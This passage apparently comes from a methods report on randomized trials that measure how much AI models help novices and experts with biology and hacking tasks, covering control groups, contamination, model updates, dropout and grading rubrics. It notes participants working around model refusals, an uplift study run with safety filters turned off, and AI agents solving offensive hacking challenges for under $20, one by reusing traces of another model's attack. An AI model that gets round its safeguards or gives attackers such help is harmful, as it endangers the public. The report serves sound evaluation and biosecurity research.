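Paskov and colleagues found that what control groups were allowed varied widely. Some had only a search engine or other non-AI tools, and some had human experts or alternative software. One interviewee pointed out that a control group always has some technology, citing studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers without Copilot still had autocomplete in their editors, so those studies measured what Copilot added to it.

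The table gives four options for the invented study. The averages for the older AI and the human adviser are new assumptions. The AI group averages 55 in every row except the second, where it also has the specialist software and averages 57.

| Control group's tools | Question the study answers | Control average | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet search without AI | What does the AI add to information that is already online? | 50 | 5 |
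| Internet search and specialist software | What does the AI add for a well-equipped professional? | 56 | 1 |
| An older AI | What does the new model add to AI that people already have? | 53 | 2 |
| A human adviser | Can the AI replace a knowledgeable helper? | 57 | −2 |

All four figures describe the same AI system, so a developer who quoted only the 1 and a critic who quoted only the 5 could both be accurate.

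Most of the biology studies, including those by OpenAI, Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, give the control group internet search without AI. This comparison measures everything that AI contributes, and keeping it the same lets researchers track that total across generations of models. But it is becoming artificial, because ordinary search engines now include AI answers. If AI adds 5 points over search without AI, and the answers in an ordinary search engine account for 1 of those points, the uplift over searching as people do it now is 4 points.

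Ordinary professional tools are suitable for a study of insiders, such as laboratory staff or working security testers, as long as both groups have them. If only the control group had the specialist software in the second row, the control group would average 56 and the AI group 55, and the AI would appear to hurt performance.

Giving the comparison group an older AI makes sense when a developer is deciding whether to release another model and several are already available. METR's pilot did this, comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. The drawback is that studies can miss a large change that happens in small steps. If each of five releases adds 2 points to the one before, each study will find a small effect, even though the total gain is 10 points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns of this "ratcheting" when developers judge a model only against other models, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees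 called it a "boiling frog" problem.

A human adviser is a demanding comparison and hard to standardize, because the result depends on the adviser's skill. In a hazardous subject, it would also mean paying an expert to coach people through tasks that researchers would rather not teach. The comparison is relevant mainly to attackers who could recruit such an expert. Hong and colleagues were studying novices working alone, so they blocked email and messaging in both groups and let people read online forums but not post.

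For a decision about releasing a model, the most useful control group has whatever tools attackers would otherwise use. These will often include an older AI, in which case a third group with internet search but no AI is worth keeping to measure AI's total effect. In a small study, adding this group makes the results noticeably less precise. Dividing the 40 experts into three groups leaves about 13 in each and raises the standard error of any one comparison from 4.7 points to 5.9. Researchers who can include only one control group should at least explain their choice, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested agreeing on standard sets of tools for common settings to make studies easier to compare.

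### RAND's hacking trial and its mixture of models

A study can also give different AI systems to different people and report one result for all of them. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking challenges, half with access to AI and half without. The institute wanted to know about attackers below expert level, so the trial included novices and people with more technical experience.

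On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among the technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The novices gained most on the opening questions, and Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI helped them get started and stay motivated.

Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so the gain of 18 points for novices, against 5 for the others, is only weak evidence that novices benefit more. If novices made up half the sample, each group had about 39 of them, and the 95% confidence interval around the 18 points could extend as much as 22 points either way.

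The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. An estimate that pools several models is an average weighted by how much people used each one, and it may not match the effect of any of them. Suppose half of the AI group in the invented study uses a model that adds 8 points and the other half uses one that adds 2. The measured uplift will be 5, which is too low for judging the worst case because an attacker who can choose will pick the better model.

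Separating the models afterward doesn't help much in a small study. Comparing the 10 people who had the better model with the 20 control participants gives a standard error of 5.8 points. RAND had about 78 people with AI, which would be about 16 per model if they were spread evenly over five models, before any division by skill. If participants choose their own models, the comparison also reflects differences between the people who choose each one.

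Pooling models is a reasonable way to measure what access to a leading chatbot did for people in late 2025, but the result can't show how much any single model helped. Zhang and colleagues pooled models differently, by giving each person several at once. About half of the participants with LLMs expressed uncertainty when comparing the models' answers. A determined person would probably also consult more than one model, but the resulting uplift can only be attributed to the models together.

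Refusals were another source of unequal tools in RAND's trial. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people, or about one in five of the whole AI group, had to follow up three or more times. If the study is about models as the public uses them, the estimate should include the effect of refusals, because safeguards are part of the product. If it is about an attacker who can get around the safeguards, the estimate is probably too low. Hong and colleagues turned off the filters that screen for dangerous requests, which is one more reason not to compare their result directly with RAND's.

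### How quickly agents overtook the chatbots

RAND published the trial in May 2026, by which time the trial's chatbots were a poor guide to what novices could use. In April, RAND had tried the same challenges with Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The instructions contained no real knowledge of hacking, and the person in charge did little more than deal with frozen processes. The trial's participants had eight hours and chatbots from 2025, and almost none of them solved the harder challenges.

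The trial's findings may still be correct for those chatbots. But anyone who relied on the trial in mid-2026 to judge how much AI could help an unskilled attacker would have badly underestimated the risk.

The retest used newer models and also let them act on a computer instead of only giving advice, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models through Claude Code, or giving people the 2026 models in a chat window, would help separate the two effects. The retest also had no control group and hardly any human involvement, so it measured what the agents could do rather than how much they helped people.

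Sperisen and colleagues noticed that one model had saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made on a target. This was possible only because the target still carried traces of the earlier attack. A human participant could similarly gain a tool that the others lack by inheriting a computer with a previous person's files or search history, so researchers should restore every machine and target to its original state between sessions.

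### OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4

In OpenAI's study, only the experts had the research version of GPT-4, which did not refuse hazardous questions. Within each cohort, everyone who got GPT-4 had the same version, so the difference between cohorts doesn't bias the uplift measured for either one. But because the versions differed, the study can't show whether expertise caused the experts' larger gain.

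Suppose that in a study like the invented one, the standard version of GPT-4 raises everyone's score by 5 points, and removing refusals raises it by another 3. Experts with the research version would gain 8 points, and students with the standard version would gain 5. Experts would seem to benefit more from AI even though expertise made no difference.

A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', though these counts include a few technical errors. OpenAI also observed that students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the model's safeguards.

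The versions differed in other ways too. In one example, the research version listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10, which may have helped the experts' completeness scores. It also used more statistics and more readily cited sources with web addresses, some of them invented. But we can't assume that the version without safeguards was better at everything. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a model with safeguards sometimes outscores the version without them, possibly because the training that removes refusals also damages the model's abilities. So we can't correct for the differences by subtracting a simple amount from the experts' result.

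OpenAI had a good reason to restrict the research version to vetted experts in a monitored facility. It also hoped that a model that answered without coaxing would make up for the experts' lack of practice with AI. It could have kept the restriction and still learned more by dividing the 50 experts into three groups of about 17: one without GPT-4, one with the standard version and one with the research version. Comparing the last two groups would show how much refusals hindered experts, and the experts using the standard version could be compared more fairly with the students. However, the smaller groups would make each estimate less precise.

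### Comparing novices with experts in the Scale AI and SecureBio study

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organization SecureBio, compared novices who had LLMs with both a control group and experts who had no LLMs. The novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of the four sets of questions that had expert scores. This is the study's most striking finding, but it doesn't prove that AI turns a beginner into an expert.

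The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes for the same kinds of question. The rules about tools were more alike. The experts could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues, and the control novices could use the ordinary web. But an expert may have had subscriptions and software that a novice did not.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with LLMs scored 0.277, experts 0.222 and novices without LLMs 0.051. On a test about working with human pathogens, the scores were 0.413, 0.310 and 0.104, in the same order. On a molecular biology test, experts scored higher than novices with LLMs, 0.325 to 0.253. With more time, the experts might have matched the novices with LLMs on the first two tests.

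Some of the assisted novices' lead over the experts may come from their longer time limit, because their scores rose over time on most sets of tasks, including the one about pathogens. But time alone doesn't explain how well they did, because the control novices had just as long and their scores barely improved as they worked. Participants had to submit their best guess every 30 minutes, so Zhang and colleagues could investigate the effect of the longer limit by comparing the novices' half-hour answers with the experts' scores. Even a fair comparison would leave out experts who use LLMs themselves, and they might be further ahead of novices than expected from either group's scores.

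None of this affects the uplift among novices, because both groups of novices had the same time limits. That uplift was large, with LLMs raising the novices' estimated accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The reported factor of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

The study's comparison of people with models working alone has a similar problem. In the long virology exercise, the instructions for human participants accidentally left out a section that accounted for three of the ten grading criteria for the final part. The researchers scored people on the other seven criteria and the models on all ten. Both groups of novices had the same faulty instructions, so the mistake doesn't favor either group, but the models' scores aren't strictly comparable with the novices' scores.

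### Standardizing machines, tools and training

The surest way to give both groups the same tools is for the researchers to supply them. Hong and colleagues issued Chromebooks and smartphones, which participants could use only during study sessions, and everyone opened the permitted resources from a custom homepage. Both groups had equally equipped laboratories and chose materials from the same inventory.

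They also published a list of what was allowed, with reasons. Participants could use search engines, public databases, online textbooks, educational sites and video. They could read question-and-answer sites, forums and social media but not post on them, and anything that would let them ask someone for help was blocked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, but no others, so that the quality of the help would vary less.

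Readers learn much more from such a list than from the phrase "internet access". In Hong and colleagues' trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. A control group without video might have done much worse, and the AI would then have looked more useful. A good list also includes software versions and paid subscriptions, since two people using the same database may see different amounts of it.

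If participants bring their own tools, researchers should ask about them before assigning participants to groups. The questions can cover software, subscriptions, private collections of scripts or notes, and AI products, and how often each person uses each one. Answers collected after assignment may reflect the person's group, because control participants have more reason to look for substitutes for the AI.

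Researchers who have an inventory of participants' tools can randomize owners and non-owners of an important tool separately, as they can with people of different AI skill. If 15 of the 40 experts own the specialist software, one group gets seven of them and the other gets eight. That leaves an imbalance worth 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example. Separate randomization doesn't address overlap, nor should it.

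The two groups also need matching interfaces. Suppose the AI comes in a workspace with a notepad and a timer, while control participants have to switch between browser tabs. If the AI raises scores by 5 points and the workspace raises them by another 2, the measured uplift will be 7 points instead of 5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group the same layout with the AI features disabled, and testing both versions in a pilot.

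Matching the tools can go too far. The same guideline tells researchers to match the mental effort of using the two interfaces, but saving mental effort may be one of the ways AI helps. A control group working in an awkward imitation of a chatbot may also do worse than it would in an ordinary browser, which would inflate the measured uplift. It is better to match incidental features, such as the notepad and the timer, and let both groups search the web as they usually do.

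Training should be equal too. If only the AI group gets four hours of instruction, the measured uplift includes any benefit from what the lessons taught about planning and checking work. Hong and colleagues gave all participants a four-hour introduction to LLMs before assigning them to groups, and OpenAI also trained everyone. This means half of the participants learn to use something they won't have, which costs money and may disappoint them, but both groups start with the same training.

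### Uniformity and realism

Using standard machines takes away little realism in a study of novices, who seldom own specialist tools, but it can take away a lot in a study of professionals. An experienced security tester is less effective without her own scripts, and AI may seem valuable because it replaces what the researchers took away. In the invented study with overlap, AI adds 5 points when the specialist software is banned, but it would add only 1 point for someone who normally has that software. The 5-point result would be accurate for people without the software but would overstate the uplift for well-equipped insiders.

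If participants use their own computers, they can work as they usually do, but the researchers may not know exactly what they used and will find it harder to tell whether control participants are using forbidden AI. Differences in equipment also make scores more variable.

For experts, a workable compromise is to give both groups standard machines with the usual professional tools and let participants add personal files or scripts that they declared in the inventory. The researchers can check these additions for built-in AI before the first session. This takes more preparation than either extreme, and licenses for professional software can be expensive. If the budget won't cover them, internet search alone is a defensible control condition, as long as the researchers present the result as what AI adds for people who otherwise have only internet search.

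## Keeping participants to their assigned conditions

A study that begins with comparable groups and equal tools can still go wrong once people start work. Control participants may secretly use AI or pick up its advice from friends in the other group, the model may change, and staff may help people who get stuck. Participants also know which group they are in, which can affect how hard they try and whether they stay to the end.

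### How contamination lowers the measured uplift

Contamination happens when control participants use AI despite instructions not to. Suppose two of the 20 control participants in the invented study (10%) secretly use the AI under test and get its full benefit of 5 points. The control group's average rises by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, to 50.5, and the measured uplift falls from 5 points to 4.5. If *c* is the share of control participants who do this, the measured uplift is the true uplift multiplied by 1 − *c*.

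Half a point is small next to this study's standard error of 4.7 points, but the loss can be larger if the cheaters use a better product than the one being tested. If a newer public model raises each cheater's score by 15 points, the control group averages 51.5 and the measured uplift is 3.5 points.

People in the AI group can also depart from their condition by ignoring the AI. If two of the 20 never open it, the AI group averages 54.5. Whether that is an error depends on the study's purpose. A developer who wants to know what happens when people get access to a model should count those who don't use it, but someone studying what the model does for its users should not.

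### Analyzing people by assigned group

The standard way to deal with rule-breaking is to count all participants in their assigned groups, whatever they did. Medical researchers call this intention-to-treat analysis. In the example with two cheaters, it gives 4.5 points. The alternative, per-protocol analysis, includes only people who followed the rules, which seems at first to get back to 5.

It works only if the cheaters are typical of their group. People may cheat because they are struggling, or because they are skilled enough to get around the restrictions. The table shows the result for three kinds of cheater, in a control group that would average 50 if nobody cheated.

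| Score of each cheater without AI | Uplift by assigned group | Uplift after dropping the cheaters | Uplift by assigned group, divided by 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 65 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5 |

Dropping control participants who used AI reintroduces selection bias because it removes people from only one group. The AI group also contains people who would have cheated if assigned to the control group, but nobody can identify them because they were allowed to use AI.

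The last column shows a better correction. Everyone in the AI group used AI, compared with 10% of the control group, so assignment changed AI use by 90 percentage points. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives 5 and keeps both groups intact. Statisticians call this the complier average causal effect. It is correct only if assignment affects scores through AI use alone and the researchers know how many people cheated. If only one of the two cheaters confesses, the calculation gives 4.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 4.7. The correction also raises the standard error from 4.7 points to 5.3.

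Analyzing participants by assigned group is usually the cautious choice in a drug trial, because contamination makes it harder for a company to show that its drug works. But contamination favors an AI developer hoping to show that its model gives attackers little help. Researchers should still report the result by assigned group first, but a finding of "no significant uplift" means much less without an estimate of how many control participants used AI.

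### Sharing between participants

Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination from spillover, in which the AI's influence reaches control participants through other people. The risk is greatest in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where participants talk to each other. Suppose someone in the AI group mentions a trick over lunch. If the trick is worth 2 points and reaches half of the control group, the control group's average rises to 51 and the measured uplift falls to 4. The people who benefit may not know that the trick came from a chatbot, so asking them whether they used AI won't reveal the spillover.

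Sharing within one group makes the usual standard error too small. Twenty people who pool their notes behave partly like one team, so their scores carry less information than 20 independent scores. If the study is about attackers working in teams, researchers can randomize whole teams and give each team one score. The invented study would then have only 10 teams of four.

### AI models that change midway

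One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described a model that began refusing more requests after an update. The model's name stayed the same, and the team lost access to the earlier version. Changes to safety filters, hidden instructions or built-in tools can have the same effect. Suppose an update reduces the AI's benefit from 5 points to 1, and half of the AI group finish before the update. The measured uplift will be 3 points, an average that is wrong for both versions.

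If an update to the AI tool reaches everyone in the AI group at the same point in their work, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but the result describes a product that changed during the study. If participants use different versions at the same time, the AI group no longer represents a single condition that can be compared with the control group. Updates are more likely during longer studies, and an exercise that lasts one afternoon may avoid them.

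The best protection against product changes is an agreement with the provider to keep one version available, with the same filters and settings, until the last participant finishes. Without that agreement, researchers can record the version at every session and ask the model the same few harmless questions each morning. A sudden change in its answers or refusals would show roughly when the product changed.

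### Observers who help

In a pilot described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked 10 employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. The task took three days, and people who failed could try again.

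On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished, and laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three of the four and two of the three. Chance could easily produce differences this small. The completion rates are also unreliable because experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, and the researchers warn against treating those rates as ground truth.

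Offering help to both groups can still bias the comparison, because one group may need it more. Suppose an expert's hint adds 4 points for anyone who gets stuck, and half of the control group get stuck but only a quarter of the AI group do. The hints raise the control group's average by 2 points and the AI group's by 1, so an uplift of 5 is measured as 4. At Los Alamos, participants could also get help writing another prompt, which improves their use of AI as well as their progress on the task.

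The pilot's recommendations for observers also make sense for larger studies. Observers need a clear standard for when to step in, particularly for safety, and for how to avoid influencing the work. Several people should take notes independently, recording what participants do without guessing what they think. In a study of attackers working alone, researchers should keep participants apart so they can't copy each other.

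Researchers can avoid giving hints by dividing a task into stages that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one. For example, a participant who fails the first day's work can start the second day with materials that staff have prepared. This gives researchers data from every participant on every stage, but it makes the task less realistic, because a real attacker who failed one stage would not be handed the materials for the next.

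While designing the study, the researchers also closely observed volunteers using a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, a problem that completion rates would not have revealed.

### Effort, expectations and dropout

Participants know whether they are using a chatbot. A control participant who hoped to try the latest AI may lose interest, while another may work harder to prove that she can manage without it. Suppose the true uplift is 5 points. The measured uplift would rise to 7 if disappointment lowered the control group's average by 2 points, and fall to 3 if rivalry raised it by 2.

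Paskov and colleagues say that researchers have to decide whether expectations are a source of error or part of how AI affects people. The answer depends on the expectation. A beginner who trusts a chatbot may persist longer with a difficult task, and an attacker might do the same, so a study of misuse should count that persistence. Disappointment at being assigned to the control group exists only because of the experiment, so researchers should try to reduce it. They can promise the control group access afterward and avoid advertising the study as a chance to use AI. They can also ask both groups about their effort as they work, to see whether one is giving up.

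Some participants drop out altogether. Suppose four control participants who would have scored 35 leave the invented study. The other 16 average 53.75, so the measured uplift falls from 5 points to 1.25. The comparison can be unfair even when both groups lose the same fraction of their members, in this case a fifth. If four people who would have scored 70 also leave the AI group, its average falls to 51.25 and the measured uplift becomes −2.5.

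On a pass-or-fail task, researchers can count people who leave without finishing as not having passed. Missing scores are harder to fill in, but researchers can calculate the most that those scores could change the result. It is better to collect as many results as possible, including from people who broke the rules or stopped using the AI.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues faced nearly all of these problems. The research organization Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. The 153 participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from three companies. They worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions, on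 five tasks that were modeled on the steps of making a virus but involved no dangerous viruses.

The primary outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed them, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group, which worked without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in the internet group's favor to 6.9 points in the AI group's favor.

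Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the result rules out a gain of that size. But so few people succeeded that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect." That is fair if a large effect means 20 percentage points, but less fair if it means doubled odds.

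Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These findings point to a modest benefit, but they are weaker evidence than a planned result would have been, because they come from overlapping data and the researchers chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

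Attendance was good, with 128 people, 64 in each group, coming to at least 35 sessions. The choice of whom to analyze affected the results most in the cell-growing task. In the analysis by assigned group, 68.8% of people with AI and 55.3% of people without it succeeded (p = 0.059). Among the 128 regular attenders, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).

The first result is the better one, even though the second is below the usual 5% threshold. People whose work was going well had more reason to keep coming, so the regular attenders in the two groups may have differed, even though their numbers were equal. The researchers also tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the threshold to 1.25%.

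In an exit survey, four control participants admitted using AI, two once and two occasionally. 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four didn't change any conclusion. Even if all seven who didn't answer had also used AI, and all 11 had received its full benefit, the planned gain of 21.6 points would still have appeared as about 18.5. AI use in the control group therefore can't explain the missing effect unless many participants lied. Their answers are hard to check because they spent 156 hours in the laboratory and the rest of the eight weeks at home with their own phones. Hong and colleagues banned studying between sessions but had no technical means of preventing it.

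The AI condition changed as companies released new models. Everyone in the AI group got GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the end. The comparison was still fair because they all got each model at the same time, but the result mostly describes models from before August. In an account of lessons from the trial, METR counts four frontier models launched during it. METR also points out that giving participants another model is easy once they have been recruited. However, adding a model to an existing group makes the result harder to interpret. A separate group for the new model would be more informative, if the budget allowed for more people.

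There was little sign of unequal effort. Both groups rated their effort at 5.7 on average in the first week. In the last week, the averages were 5.4 without AI and 5.1 with it, a small difference given how much individuals varied. The groups' opinions of AI diverged more clearly, as control participants became more convinced that it would have helped them and participants who had it became less convinced that it did.

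### What logs reveal that scores can't

A score shows that someone failed, but not whether the cause was poor laboratory technique or bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to investigate the DNA task. Participants had to choose the right materials before doing any laboratory work, and AI should have been able to help with that step entirely on a screen. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong ones in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method.

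According to the transcript analysis published in November 2026, the models often gave wrong advice. They had particular trouble with poorly written requests, which are common among beginners. Models from 2026 handle such requests better, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore not good evidence that current models give novices little help.

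The success rate of up to 41% at the hands-on stage covers only the 29 people who used the right materials and method. They may have been more capable to begin with, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. Treating the 29 as typical repeats the mistake of analyzing only the people who followed the rules.

Logs can also show how much people used the AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, usage ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Two people left within 48 hours without using the AI, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image. Heavy users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. People may have asked more questions when their work was going badly, so this doesn't prove that using the AI more was useless.

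### Which lessons carry over to experts

Both laboratory studies tested novices, so the estimate of 1.42 is weak evidence about trained scientists. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts are better at recognizing wrong answers and asking precise questions. If so, the models' mistakes would do them less harm, but experts also need less basic instruction. These differences have opposite effects on how much the models help, and a study of novices can't show which effect is larger.

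In studies of experts, contamination dilutes uplift by the same formula, dropping violators creates the same problem, and transcripts are just as useful for explaining a result. But the rules are harder to enforce. A ban on homework is almost meaningless for a biologist who spends the rest of the week doing biology, perhaps with AI. She may also miss AI more than a student who seldom used it.

METR expects studies of expert teams to be substantially harder in other ways, partly because success is more difficult to define in original research than in an established procedure. The novice trial had already cost $1.9 million and taken four people more than a year.

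### Safeguards and their cost in realism

Most ways of keeping participants to their assigned conditions also make the study less like ordinary work. Paskov and colleagues heard about this trade-off repeatedly.

| Safeguard | What it does | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Proctors | Deter secret AI use and conversation | People may work differently when someone is watching |
| Blocked sites | Keep known AI tools out of the control group's browsers | The web loses features that people normally use |
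| Managed laptops | Prevent people from installing other software | Experts lose their own files and scripts |
| Separate schedules or rooms | Limit sharing between groups | People lose contact with colleagues who might help |
| Fixed model version | Gives the whole AI group the same product | Attackers can switch to newer models |
| Logs | Record which tools people used and how | People may avoid questions they would ask in private |
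| Amnesty question at exit | Estimates contamination that other safeguards missed | Almost none, because the work is over |
| Pay that doesn't depend on scores | Removes a reason to cheat | Participants may be less driven than attackers |

Separate schedules can also introduce error. If the AI group always works in the morning and the control group in the afternoon, any effect of the time of day becomes part of the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided this by putting both groups in each session, in separate spaces.

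An amnesty question works only if participants believe they won't be penalized for answering honestly. Researchers should settle everyone's pay first, then ask how often participants used AI and for what. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also recommended monitoring control participants and removing violators. But removal gives participants a reason to hide what they did and brings back the selection problem, so it is usually better to keep violators in their assigned group and record what they used.

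Pay involves the hardest compromise. A large prize for the best score might make participants as determined as an attacker, but it also rewards control participants for cheating. If a prize raised the share of cheaters in the invented study from 10% to 30%, the measured uplift would fall from 4.5 points to 3.5. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol. This kind of bonus gives people a reason to stay without rewarding a high score, though it won't make a student as persistent as an attacker.

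Proctors and a ban on personal phones can prevent most contamination in a one-day study. When a study lasts weeks, participants go home every evening, so the researchers depend much more on them to report honestly at the end whether they kept to their assigned conditions.

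## Setting up rubrics, graders and blind grading

After the sessions, researchers have to score each participant's work. Some work needs almost no interpretation. In a hacking contest like NeuroGrid, for example, a player either finds the hidden flag or doesn't. But if the work is a written plan, somebody has to read it and judge how good it is.

### Choosing between a working result and a written plan

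Graders have little to disagree about when the result is a flag or a working laboratory product, and a participant's writing style can't affect it. Such a result also shows that the participant did the task instead of describing it. In the Los Alamos pilot, someone grading participants' notes might have passed all seven people who finished, including the two whose protein the laboratory tests did not confirm.

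The main drawback of pass/fail grading is that it loses information, because a near miss counts the same as a blank page. Suppose the researchers in the invented study recorded only whether each expert reached 60 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about 25% of the control group and 37% of the AI group would pass. The researchers would need about 70 participants instead of 40 to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

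The loss of information is greater when hardly anyone succeeds, as in the Active Site trial. Counting completed stages recovers some of it, but someone then has to define when a stage is complete, and the reanalysis of that trial showed how much the definition can matter.

Written answers are cheaper to collect than practical results, and participants can cover every stage of a long project in one afternoon. In hazardous subjects they are often the only option, since researchers can't let people carry out a dangerous plan to see whether it works. But a plan can read well and fail in practice, and its score depends on who grades it. If researchers can find a harmless task with a clear result that a fair share of participants will reach, that result is a better main outcome than a written score.

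### Writing the rubric and trying it out

A rubric is a set of written rules for scoring answers. For OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the biosecurity company Gryphon Scientific wrote a separate rubric for each task, based on what an excellent answer would contain. The accuracy score depended on whether an answer included all the key steps, and the completeness score on whether it included the practical details needed to carry them out. Checking an answer point by point leaves less room for general impressions than judging its overall quality in one step.

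Under OpenAI's rule, a participant who missed a basic step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the task, because those steps would fail without it. This rule is realistic, but it magnifies grading mistakes. Suppose the task in the invented study is to plan the recovery of a crashed web server, in five steps worth 20 points each. One control participant's plan deserves 80 points, but the grader overlooks its first step, checking that the backup is intact. If points are simply added up, the plan loses 20 points, the control group's average falls from 50 to 49 and the measured uplift is 6. Under OpenAI's rule, the plan loses all 80 points, the average falls to 46 and the measured uplift is 9. Researchers who use such a rule should have two graders check the basic steps independently.

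*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a rubric too rigid to accept alternative units can hide real ability, while one that is too lenient can reward guesses. In an uplift study, rigid wording may also favor one group. If the rubric accepts only the textbook name for a step and the AI supplies it, control participants who describe the step in their own words lose points.

Researchers can find such problems by scoring pilot answers from people outside the main study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing the rubric's scores with experts' judgment and looking for items on which nearly everyone gets the top or bottom score. OpenAI's innovation scores may have been low because participants chose familiar methods they knew would work. Researchers can't learn much about uplift from a score that is near the bottom for everybody. The pilot answers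 should include some written with AI and some without, or the rubric may suit only one kind.

### Training graders and measuring agreement

Graders can use the same pilot answers for practice. Each grader scores a few alone, and then they compare scores and work out why they differed. One of *STREAM*'s sample reports describes a two-hour session of this kind. The graders should have no other role in the study, because someone who supervised the participants might recognize their work.

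Even after training, graders differ in severity, so some score the same answer lower than others do. Suppose grader A scores everything 4 points lower than grader B. If A marks 15 of the 20 control answers but only 5 of the 20 AI-assisted ones, the control group loses 3 points on average and the AI group loses 1, so a true uplift of 5 points is measured as 7. Giving each grader the same number of answers from both groups removes this error. Shuffling the answers also keeps one group's work from being graded mostly late in the session, when a grader's standards may have changed.

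Researchers can't tell how much graders differ unless at least two of them score the same answers. Suppose two graders each pass or fail 40 answers. Both pass 12, both fail 20, and each passes four that the other fails. They agree on 32 of the 40, or 80%. But each of them passes 40% of the answers, so even if they picked at random, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

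**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa corrects the graders' agreement for chance. If they agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 52% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when passes are rare. If both graders fail the same 32 of 40 answers and each passes four that the other fails, they still agree on 80%, but kappa is −0.11 because they never pass the same answer.

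For scores on a scale, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than differences between graders scoring the same answer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests setting a minimum, such as 0.70.

High agreement doesn't mean that the scores are right, as six answers from the invented study show.

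| Answer | Correct score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 40 | 36 | 35 |
| Control 2 | 50 | 45 | 47 |
| Control 3 | 60 | 57 | 56 |
| AI group 1 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| AI group 2 | 55 | 56 | 54 |
| AI group 3 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| **Uplift** | **5** | **9** | **9** |

The variance between answers is about 108, and the variance between the graders' scores for the same answer is about 1.2. The ICC is therefore 108 ÷ (108 + 1.2), or 0.99, which is nearly perfect. Yet both graders take an average of 4 points off the control answers and find an uplift of 9.

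Random disagreement does much less harm. If a single grader marked every answer with an ICC of 0.70, the standard error of the invented study would rise from 4.7 points to 5.7. Averaging two independent graders' scores would lower it to 5.2 but would not remove a bias they share. Graders with the same training and taste for well-organized prose may well share one. To detect such a bias, researchers need to compare the scores with something other than another grader's opinion, such as whether a harmless plan works when a technician follows it.

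### Settling disagreements and fixing the rules

When two graders differ, researchers can average their scores, ask a third person or have the graders discuss the answer. Averaging is simple and works well for small differences. A large difference often means that a grader misread the answer, so it makes sense to set a limit, say 15 points, beyond which a third grader scores the answer without seeing the first two scores. Discussion can also correct misreadings, but the more confident grader may prevail. Researchers should keep the original scores, because scores that graders have discussed will make agreement look better than it was.

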